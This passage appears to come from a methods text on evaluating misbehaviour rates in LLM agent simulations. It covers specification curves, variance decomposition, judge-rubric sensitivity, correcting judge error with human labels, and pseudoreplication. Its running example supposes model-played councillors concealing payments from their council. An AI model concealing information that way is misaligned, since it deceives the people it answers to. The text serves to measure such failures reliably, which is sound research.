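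- the share above a threshold t, which is the total weight of the configurations with p(c) > t

The choice can decide which of two models looks safer. Call the model in the town council model A, and suppose that the researcher repeats the sweep with a model B, whose councillors conceal payments in 3% of runs under every configuration. With equal weights, the true values are:

| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Lower |
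|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with the bare wording and an election | 10% | 3% | B |
| Rate with the full code of conduct and an election | 1% | 3% | A |
| Average over all 120 configurations | 1.9% | 3% | A |
| Maximum | 10% | 3% | B |
| Share of configurations above 2% | 10% | 100% | A |
| Share of configurations above 5% | 10% | 0% | B |

All six rows are correct, and a researcher who wanted to recommend either model could find three that support it.

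The choice of score also changes real model rankings. *State of What Art?* (2024), a study of how language models respond to paraphrased instructions, compared models by their score on the original instruction, their average score over paraphrases and their best score on any paraphrase. On the vast majority of tasks, the top three models on the original instruction differed from the top three by average score and by best score.

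With fifty runs per configuration, the average rate is estimated more accurately than the maximum. The average uses all 6,000 runs, so its standard error is only about 0.2 percentage points for either model. The maximum is biased upward by the winner's curse. The highest measured rate would average about 17% for model A and 11% for model B, although the true maxima are 10% and 3%.

The share of configurations above 2% is also hard to measure. Counting the configurations with a significant result would make the two models look nearly the same, because about 9 of model A's and 7 or 8 of model B's would reach the required 4 violations. But 12 of model A's configurations and all 120 of model B's are actually above 2%. Model B's rate of 3% is too close to the threshold for 50 runs to detect the difference reliably.

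### Specification curves

Researchers who do not want to rely on one number can show the results of every configuration. The usual method is specification-curve analysis, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) introduced in *Specification Curve*. This method and the closely related multiverse analysis both began as ways to analyse one dataset under many defensible choices. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh adapted specification-curve analysis to prompts. They asked six language models to play American voters and answer three questions from a 2024 election survey.

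The analysis has three steps.

The researcher lists the reasonable specifications by writing down every decision, the reasonable options for each, and all the combinations. Simonsohn and colleagues count a specification as reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not merely duplicate another. Crainic and colleagues varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples. This gave 2,592 combinations, and their analysis used 600 specifications. When the full set is too large to run, the researcher can run a random sample instead, although choosing its size is a separate problem.

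The researcher computes the result for each specification and plots them from lowest to highest. Marks below each point show which options produced it, so a reader can see whether, for example, all the high results share one wording. On the three questions in the voter study, the difference between simulated supporters of the two parties was in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications.

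The null hypothesis for the curve as a whole is that the effect is zero in every specification. In their main example, Simonsohn and colleagues re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most pointed in the claimed direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. To test them jointly, one shuffles the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any real link between names and deaths, and reruns all 1,728 analyses. Repeating this many times shows what curves look like when names have no effect.

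To test the effect of an election in the town council, a researcher could compare 50 runs with an election to 50 runs with an ordinary scenario for each of the 20 combinations of wording and persona set. The researcher would then repeatedly shuffle the "election" label among the 100 runs in each combination, recompute the 20 differences, and count how often the shuffled curve is as extreme as the real one. This method needs two conditions to compare, so it doesn't work for a violation rate in a single scenario, which has no label to shuffle.

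The developers of specr, a software package for specification curves, held off adding the joint test for some time because they were unsure when it was appropriate, as they explain in *Inference with specification curve analysis*. Rejecting the test's null hypothesis means only that the effect is not zero everywhere. There could still be a large effect under one wording and none under the others.

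The hurricane analyses all use the same storms, but each configuration of the town council has its own 50 runs and therefore its own chance error. Even if all 120 configurations had a true rate of 2%, the sorted curve would climb from 0% to about 8.5%, and some configurations would look safer than others. A specification curve for a simulation sweep therefore needs to be compared with the curve that chance alone would produce.

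#### Which setting is responsible

Variance decomposition measures how much each dimension contributes to the spread in results. It averages the results for each option of a dimension, such as each prompt wording, over all the other settings. The dimension's share, η² (eta squared), is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance.

In model A's sweep, the bare wording has a true rate of 10% in half its configurations and 1% in the other half, so it averages 5.5%. The other four wordings average 1%. The variance of the five averages is 0.2 × 0.8 × 4.5² = 3.24 squared percentage points. The total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 9² = 7.29, so η² for wording is 0.44.

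The same method gives 0.11 for scenarios and zero for persona sets. The remaining 0.44 comes from the interaction between wording and scenario, because the bare wording causes problems only under pressure. A researcher who looked only at the separate dimensions would miss almost half of the variance. If the rates were measured from 50 runs each, chance would make up about a third of the total variance and every other share would shrink.

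On the gun-control question, Crainic and colleagues found an η² of 0.160 for the framing of the question and 0.065 for the model, and no other dimension exceeded the model's share. Added together, the six dimensions explain at most 0.485 of the variance, so more than half came from combinations of settings or from chance. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. These shares also depend on which options the researcher included, so adding a very different model would raise the model's share even with the same framings.

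A result can hold in nearly every specification and still be wrong. On the questions classed as well posed in the study, the gap between the simulated parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times the gap among real respondents.

### Which configurations count, and how much

Researchers must decide which configurations are reasonable, and competent ones may disagree. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that a specification curve cannot settle such disagreements, but they say it can show whether two researchers disagree about which analyses are valid or have merely reported different results from the same set of valid analyses. The hurricane study had drawn four published critiques, which differed on the right analysis. The curve made much of that dispute unnecessary, because the effect usually lost significance even when one kept the original study's main choices and changed a minor one.

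*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses a review process to help decide which specifications to include. AI agents with different personas analysed the same survey data on immigration and support for welfare. Every specification they tried went through critique, revision and an independent review of its methods, and the final curve contains the 4,392 that passed. This stops one researcher from choosing the list by hand, but the reviewers still need a standard for what counts as an error.

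A list can also include too many alternatives. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that unjustified ones can bury the good ones. Suppose an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better in each decision. Only 1 of the 32 combinations, about 3%, then contains the better option for every decision. With three options per decision, the figure is 0.4%. The median of such a set provides very little information about the effect of interest.

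Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting decisions before running anything. If the options are equivalent in principle, the choice is arbitrary and belongs in the specification curve. If one option is better justified, or the options answer different questions, mixing them is a mistake. If nobody knows which case applies, they recommend treating the whole analysis as exploratory.

The five wordings in the town council are hard to classify. A bare "disclose all payments" and a full paragraph on the code of conduct state the same rule, but the paragraph also explains it. One researcher could call them two versions of one instruction, while another could say that the paragraph gave the councillors better guidance. The Prisoner's Dilemma personas are easier to classify. The list and the table contain the same phrases, so they are the same question even though GPT-5.2 reacted very differently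 to them. The different reactions mean that the model's answer depends on something that should not matter.

Weighting configurations equally is a further choice, which makes sense if they are all equally likely in practice, but they rarely are. Model A averages 5.5% with the bare wording and 1% with the others. If the bare wording makes up a fraction b of real use, the average is 1 + 4.5b percent. Equal weights set b at 0.2 and give 1.9%. Once b exceeds about 0.44, model A's average is higher than model B's 3%. This could easily happen, because people in a hurry write short prompts.

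Equally weighted averages are also easy to skew, even by accident. If the researcher adds another five long-winded versions of the code of conduct, b falls to 0.1 and model A's average drops to 1.45%, though the councillors behave as before. This is a good reason for the rule against duplicate specifications and for stating where the weights come from, such as a sample of prompts that people actually use.

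An average rate cannot support some safety claims. A claim that the system is safe under any reasonable instruction is about the highest rate of misbehaviour across those instructions. If customers can write their own instructions, some will use the bare wording, and anyone who wants the councillors to misbehave will look for it. Economists have a precedent in extreme bounds analysis. In its original 1983 form, a relationship counted as robust only if it was significant in every model tried. Vaccaro also lists a worst-case summary among the ways to combine a sweep that a researcher can commit to in advance.

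However, adding configurations can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a researcher can make the same model look more dangerous by testing more of them. The maximum is hard to interpret without knowing which configurations were tested, and no finite sweep can rule out a worse wording outside that set. Estimating it also needs far more data. With 50 runs per configuration, the intervals are too wide for the town-council sweep to show that the maximum is no higher than 2%, even if no councillor ever concealed a payment. For ordinary use, an average with realistic weights is usually the better summary. The maximum is worth the extra runs when one bad configuration could do serious harm or when someone may be looking for one.

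### Matching the checks to the claim

No study can vary everything. In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues propose that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness checks behind it. They distinguish three levels of claim:

| Claim | Example from the town council | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: something can happen | Councillors sometimes conceal payments | More than one prompt, random seed and model |
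| Mechanism: why it happens | Elections make councillors conceal payments | Also personas, memory, rules of interaction, environment and measurement |
| Policy: what to do about it | A code of conduct would prevent concealment | The widest and most precise checks |

Higher stakes and more open-ended simulations also require more checks. A single correctly judged trace still proves that a failure is possible in the setup that produced it. The additional checks in the exploratory row are for researchers who want to make claims about councillors in general.

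To help researchers choose what to vary, the team made a list called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations). Eight of its dimensions change the simulation itself, such as the model, the agents' goals, their memory or the network that connects them. Five change only how the prompt presents the same simulation, such as its format, the order of instructions or the names of the agents. The team advises starting with the dimensions closest to the claimed cause and trying several alternatives on each. It also advises testing several model families before saying anything about "LLM agents" in general. For example, a researcher who had compared prose and list personas only on DeepSeek would have seen a change of 1.3 points and concluded that format hardly matters.

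An accompanying "audit card" sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it.
2. For each dimension, decide whether it should matter. An election has a counterpart in real politics, while a bulleted list does not.
3. Write down the variations, the number of runs and the criterion for preserving the claim before looking at results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of every change.
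5. Give a verdict.

The claim is *robust* if it holds throughout, *scope-limited* if it holds only under some of the conditions that should matter, *implementation-sensitive* if it depends on something that should not matter, and *inconclusive* if the checks were too few or too imprecise.

Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own experiments with GPT-5.2. They classified the claim that the agents cooperate stably in the Prisoner's Dilemma as implementation-sensitive. They classified the claim that the social network forms echo chambers as inconclusive, because the measured changes did not establish whether any condition met a set criterion for an echo chamber. The main problem was that this claim was too vague to test, since the experiment had 30 runs per condition and showed clear effects.

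In the town council, the claim might be that model A's councillors conceal payments in at most 2% of runs. It fails in the 12 configurations that combine the bare wording with pressure. If the five wordings are equivalent, the verdict is implementation-sensitive. If a fuller instruction counts as better guidance, the verdict is scope-limited, and the researcher can still claim a low rate for councils given a fuller instruction. The same 6,000 runs support either verdict, so the researcher has to classify the wordings before seeing the results.

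One objection is that such audits cost too much, especially for small laboratories. The team replies that exploratory claims need only modest checks, and that a study can list the dimensions it did not test so that others can test them. This is reasonable, but small laboratories still cannot make strong claims about expensive simulations. TRAILS also covers only the simulation, not how researchers measure its results, so a claim can pass every check and still depend on the wording of the judge's rubric.

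## The judge and its rubric as a source of different answers

A violation rate can change even after the last run has finished, because it depends on what counts as a violation. In the town council, is a payment concealed if the councillor told one colleague but not the council? Is it concealed if the councillor disclosed it only after the vote? Does the remark that things are "settled" with a contractor count as a violation? A researcher could defend either answer to each question, so there are eight possible rubrics, and each could give a different rate for the same 6,000 traces.

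Researchers can easily try different rubrics, because a new rubric only requires rescoring the existing traces, while a new prompt for the councillors requires new runs. A researcher who finds a rate of 9% surprising may look at some traces, decide that the rubric is too strict, and rewrite it until the rate looks right. Every revision may be an improvement, but if the researcher would have made none after seeing a rate of 2%, the forking-paths problem still applies.

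### Twelve wordings of one instruction

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much the wording of a judge's prompt can change its verdicts. Six language models each gave one answer to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, then classified every answer as harmful or not harmful under each of 12 prompts.

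All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. Half asked the judge to assess an answer claim by claim, and the other half asked for one overall assessment. Within each group, half the prompts gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three versions that differed only in phrasing.

| Model being judged | Lowest and highest harmful rate | Range over 12 prompts | Largest range from rephrasing alone |
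|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 24.2 points | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% to 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% to 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% to 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% to 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The range averaged 13.4 points, and rephrasing alone produced a range of 10.8 points. DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% when the system prompt read "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it read "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". Expert personas, some of which Zhang suspects made the judge stricter, cannot fully explain the differences, because the third version gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four combinations, including the two without a persona.

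DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, but the order of the models in the middle of the ranking changed between prompts. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet differed between prompts in 83.6% of the resamples. But Sonnet's rate was never more than 1.8 points above GLM-5's, and under other prompts it was up to 7.2 points below.

Most of the instability came from the 100 requests involving copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. People also disagree about when a paraphrase infringes copyright, so a judge's sensitivity to wording may depend mostly on how open to dispute the rule is, and "conceals a payment" is fairly open to dispute.

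Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the prompts produce different results but not which prompt is right. It also tested only single answers, so the same ranges may not apply to long simulation traces.

### Real changes to a rule and empty ones

A judge's verdict should change when the rubric's rule changes, but not when only the wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both on records of AI agents at work, which are closer to simulation traces than HarmBench answers are. They rewrote a safety policy in ways that three human annotators certified as equivalent, and separately replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. They also reran identical prompts to measure how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

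| Judge | Verdicts that differ when the prompt is identical | Additional changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Under the lenient policy, almost every changed verdict went from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should. Equivalent rewrites of the policy also changed verdicts. Beyond the ordinary inconsistency, moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, and altering the syntax changed 10.4% of Gemini's.

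In Weng and colleagues' results, the meaningful change had several times the effect of the meaningless ones, which contradicts their conclusion that judges respond to both with comparable strength. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge tested, showed no additional changes after equivalent rewrites. Still, a few percent of verdicts is a lot when the rate being measured is 2%. Changes in opposite directions may cancel out in the overall rate, but adding irrelevant details such as a version number changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe".

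An older and much smaller judge did far worse. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criterion in rubrics for medical answers without changing the answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". But when Bagaria and colleagues kept the rubric and replaced a satisfactory answer with an unsatisfactory one, the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. Researchers can run this kind of check on a judge before using it to score 6,000 traces.

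### The arithmetic of judge error

Two numbers describe how well a judge applies a rubric. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it detects, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it correctly passes. If p is the true violation rate, then

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

With a true rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this gives

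0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067.

The judge flags 6.7% of runs, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of those flags are false positives. The sensitivity and specificity assumed here are realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for a GPT-5.4 judge that compared criticisms in scientific reviews.

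For rare violations, specificity matters most because nearly all the runs are clean. Accuracy is nearly useless as a summary, since a judge that never reported a violation would judge 98% of the town council's traces correctly. Scoring a long trace in segments makes a false alarm more likely. With ten segments and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each, about 9.6% of clean runs would be flagged at least once.

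In the earlier sweep, where all 120 configurations have a true rate of 2%, about 2 would reach the 4 violations needed for significance if the judge were perfect. With this judge, about 52 would, and about 29 would even if no councillor ever concealed a payment. Corrections for multiple testing protect against chance findings, not against a judge's systematic errors. With 500 runs each, almost all 120 configurations would be significantly above 2%, and fresh runs scored by the same judge would confirm them.

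Judges can also miss most types of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known types of failure in customer conversations with AI agents. If a judge flags no runs, that 0% doesn't limit how high the true rate could be unless humans have checked some of the traces.

### Judge errors that create a difference

A judge may make more mistakes in some conditions than in others, which can distort comparisons between configurations, whereas a constant bias would leave them roughly intact. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the general formula for the error. If b is the observed rate minus the true rate in one condition, the error in a measured difference between conditions 1 and 2 is b₁ − b₂.

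In the town council, 3,000 runs put the councillors under pressure and 3,000 do not. Suppose the true rate of concealed payments is 2% in both groups, but councillors under pressure talk more about money and secrecy, which raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.5%. The observed rates are then 6.7% and 8.2%, and the difference has a p-value of about 0.03. The researcher would wrongly conclude that pressure makes councillors conceal payments.

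Crayton found a larger distortion in a real comparison. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer labelled unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate was 2.6% under one prompt and 33.3% under another. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the variation between prompts. On matched cases, the scorer's labels showed that a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points. The reference labels showed an increase of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Those labels came from another language model, so the true figure is still uncertain.

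Rephrasing a judge's prompt can produce false positives because each paraphrase causes slightly different errors in each condition. A researcher who tries enough paraphrases may find one whose errors favour the hypothesis. Researchers have named the general problem "LLM hacking" and measured it in text annotation, where language models label documents for social scientists. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. They found that a handful of paraphrases was enough to make virtually anything look statistically significant.

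Even without deliberate hacking, ordinary research practices led to an incorrect conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models, and for about half with smaller ones. These figures include missed effects, effects in the wrong direction and exaggerated effects, so they are not false-positive rates. Conclusions about larger effects were less likely to be wrong. Deliberately hacked results often seem not to carry over to a new model. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), six of seven configurations that produced a hacked result with one model failed to do so with the next.

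### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the town council, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true 2%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. To apply it, humans label a sample of traces without seeing the judge's verdicts. The share of human-labeled violations that the judge also flagged estimates its sensitivity, and the share of human-labeled clean traces that it passed estimates its specificity. Both must be measured on the same unit as the observed rate, so a sensitivity measured on segments cannot correct a rate for whole runs.

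The correction is very sensitive to errors in these estimates. If the researcher estimates the specificity at 97% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 4.3%. At 93%, it is −0.4%. Estimating the specificity to within two points takes about 460 human-labelled clean traces. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based one of its specificity estimates on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero.

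With so many human labels, the judge may be unnecessary. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out the condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. The town council case doesn't meet that condition, because violations are rare and false alarms are common. The table shows the margins of error for 500 randomly chosen labelled traces, assuming an unlimited supply of judged runs.

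| Use of the 500 human labels | 95% margin around a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| Estimate the rate directly and ignore the judge | ±1.2 points |
| Estimate the judge's error rates and correct its result | ±2.3 points |
| Combine human labels and judge verdicts with optimal weights | ±1.1 points |

The last row uses a version of prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's overall rate by its average disagreement with the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which a tuned version of this method gave some of the narrowest intervals. With a weak judge, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide.

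Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the labelled traces have a different violation rate from the others, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can become biased in that case. This advantage would help in a sweep, where true rates may differ between configurations, but Crayton's results give reason to doubt that the judge's error rates stay the same. The safest labels come from the configurations the researcher intends to report. Even then, the corrected estimate can be imprecise. When Crayton corrected another comparison using 48 labelled answers per prompt, a difference of 11.3 points became 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

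### Why more runs can make the interval worse

An ordinary confidence interval describes only the variation between runs. It treats the judge and the wording of the rubric as fixed, even if the researcher would have been equally happy with others. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that such intervals become less reliable as the data grow. In simplified form, the variance of a measured rate is

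(variance between runs) / n + (variance between judges) / J + (variance between wordings) / V,

where n is the number of runs, J the number of judges and V the number of wordings. More runs reduce only the first term. The interval narrows around the answer of one particular judge with one particular rubric, which may be some way from the average over all reasonable ones.

Suppose the town council's judged rate averages 6.7% over reasonable rubrics, and the choice of rubric moves it by a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who uses one rubric and the ordinary 95% interval would get:

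| Runs | Margin of the ordinary interval | Chance that it contains the average over rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±6.9 points | 91% |
| 500 | ±2.2 points | 66% |
| 5,000 | ±0.7 points | 27% |

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. Three judge models scored the answers under five prompt wordings. The ordinary confidence interval from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the average over all 15 combinations only 78% of the time.

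This objection does not apply if the researcher wants to estimate only the rate according to one named judge and rubric. The ordinary interval is fine for that purpose, but few readers care about that rate. The average over judges need not equal the true rate either, since the judges may share a bias.

In Messing's test of safety judgements, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimate, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. A further 12.4% came from wordings that affected judges differently. Such effects do not average out with only one judge, as in Zhang's study, which may be one reason the two studies seem to contradict each other. Zhang's requests also included many contestable copyright cases, while 94% of the answers in Messing's test were safe and most were clear.

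### Choosing a remedy

The easiest remedy is to commit to one rubric before the first run, preferably in a public record. This removes the temptation to re-score and makes configurations easier to compare. It does not correct the judge's errors or a badly worded rubric.

Averaging several judges reduces the influence of any one of them. On Chatbot Arena, averaging over three judges and five wordings raised Messing's agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges scored each answer separately, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared two answers directly. But judges often make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes are worth about

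k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, with 100 human labels for each pair. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, though one needs human labels to know which judge that is.

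Other panels have done somewhat better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family usually helps more than adding a new prompt. Averaging will not reveal a mistake that every judge makes, such as accepting "things are settled" as a disclosure.

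Disagreement between judges helps find traces that a human should read. Raw agreement rates can hide it when violations are rare, because two judges that each flagged 6.7% of runs at random would agree on 87.5% of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measures that subtract chance agreement. The study's six judges disagreed especially about advice in regulated fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku considered most answers unsafe and the others did not. Hidden payments are probably more like those cases than like open violence.

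Human checking is the only one of these remedies that can reveal a shared bias, and for rare violations it takes less work than one might expect. Code can do part of the job first. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted task, uses a program to count the violations it can verify and sends only the remaining records to a judge. In the town council, a program can clear every run in which no money changed hands. If those make up half of all runs, the judge's 6.7% falls to 4.2%.

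Even without that step, the judge flags only about 400 of the 6,000 traces. A person who reads them all would confirm about 108 violations, or 1.8% of runs, and discard the false alarms. The judge would have missed about 12 more. To estimate how many it could have missed, the person could also read 300 randomly chosen traces that the judge passed. If none contained a violation, the violation rate across all 6,000 runs would be at most about 2.7%, with 95% confidence.

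Human readers still need a rubric, because they can tell whether a councillor informed one colleague but not whether that should count as disclosure. Where both answers are defensible, the researcher should report the disclosure rate under each, as in a specification curve.

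## What counts as one observation

Each run of the town council contributes a single 0 or 1 to the violation rate. If the council has eight members, 50 runs of one configuration contain 400 councillors and many thousands of messages. When runs are expensive, researchers may be tempted to count councillors or messages as observations instead of runs.

Counting each councillor as a separate observation would be a mistake, because councillors in the same run influence one another. The language model writes each councillor's next action after reading what the others have said. If one councillor suggests early on that a payment should stay private, the rest may agree, while in another run the idea never comes up. Rounds within a run aren't independent either, since each one starts where the last one ended.

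Suppose each run has eight councillors who always act together, and all eight conceal a payment in 2 of 50 runs. The rate is 4% whether the researcher counts runs (2 of 50) or councillors (16 of 400). But if the null hypothesis is that the true rate is at most 2%, the p-value is 0.26 when the researcher counts runs and 0.008 when they count councillors. The second p-value is too low because it counts each run's result eight times, as if the councillors had acted independently.

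Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives the example of two rats from a population with a true mean of 50, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true mean. Using one average per rat gives −46.3 to 119.4, which contains the true mean but is wide because there are only two rats. More measurements of the same two rats would narrow the first interval without adding information about other rats. Lazic found the error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

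### The design effect

How much information the extra agents add depends on how similar they are. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on whole groups of students, gives the standard formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of agents per run, and r is the correlation between agents in the same run, which is the share of the total variance that lies between runs. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent agents, just as Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. With 8 agents per run and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so 80 agents in 10 runs are equivalent to about 26 independent agents.

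| Correlation within a run | Design effect for 8 agents | What 80 agents in 10 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 59 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 26 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a researcher who treats the 80 agents as independent gets a confidence interval only a little over half as wide as it should be, and a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 27%. Larger councils help only up to a point, because with 10 runs and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of councillors would provide no more information than about 33 independent ones.

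With one run per condition, the problem is worse, because the data can't separate the effect of the condition from random variation between runs. Lazic cites a calculation in which two groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, give a false-positive rate of 37%. With 625 agents in each group, even a correlation of 0.01 would give a rate of about 47%.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks of 625 and 604 agents. Their main comparison shows one run per network, with error bars computed across agents. Those error bars describe only the agents in that run, and a second run might have settled at a different level of cooperation. By contrast, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology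 forum 30 times with different random seeds and computed its intervals across runs.

Researchers who care about individual agents can still use the agent-level data by averaging the agents within each run, or by resampling whole runs to estimate uncertainty, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does for any grouped data. The correction can be large even when the observations don't interact. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

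### Identical agents, with and without conversation

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation affects copies of one model. Each run had eight agents with the same model (Qwen3-122B), system prompt and sampling settings. The agents initially differed only in their private briefs. Half received one brief and half received another, and the two briefs framed the same decision through somewhat different values.

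In one scenario the agents divided a $10 million community grant, and in the other a $5 million budget for introducing AI at a company. In the main condition they talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always with agents who had the same brief. In the control condition they had the briefs but did not talk. Before and after, every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to either budget. Zheng and colleagues added up the absolute changes in each agent's five trait scores and averaged the totals over the eight agents, giving one number per run.

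| What the agents did between questionnaires | Runs per scenario | Average change, community grant | Average change, company budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 30 rounds of writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation raised the change by 0.917 in the first scenario and 0.912 in the second, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. Zheng and colleagues tested these differences with an exact permutation test, which reassigns the condition labels among the 13 runs in all 1,287 possible ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. In the first scenario, only the actual labelling gave a difference that large, so the p-value was 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the second, the p-value was 0.0039.

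Random variation in the questionnaire answers does not explain the result. When the team repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, the agents without conversation gave identical answers both times, and the differences grew to 1.227 and 1.094. Results for other models varied. In a follow-up with 8 runs against 5, two of five models showed a significant effect in both scenarios, and one showed it in only one scenario. GPT-4.1-mini's answers barely changed, and the fifth model's answers were too close to random to be informative.

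The evidence that conversation itself caused the shift is weaker. In the solo condition, each agent reasoned about the budget alone, and this reproduced 75% of the shift in one scenario and 78% in the other. The remaining differences of 0.230 and 0.200 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The team also matched the two conditions only on the number of model calls, because it had not recorded how much text the talking agents produced. Much of the effect may therefore come from having a long history in the prompt, whoever wrote it.

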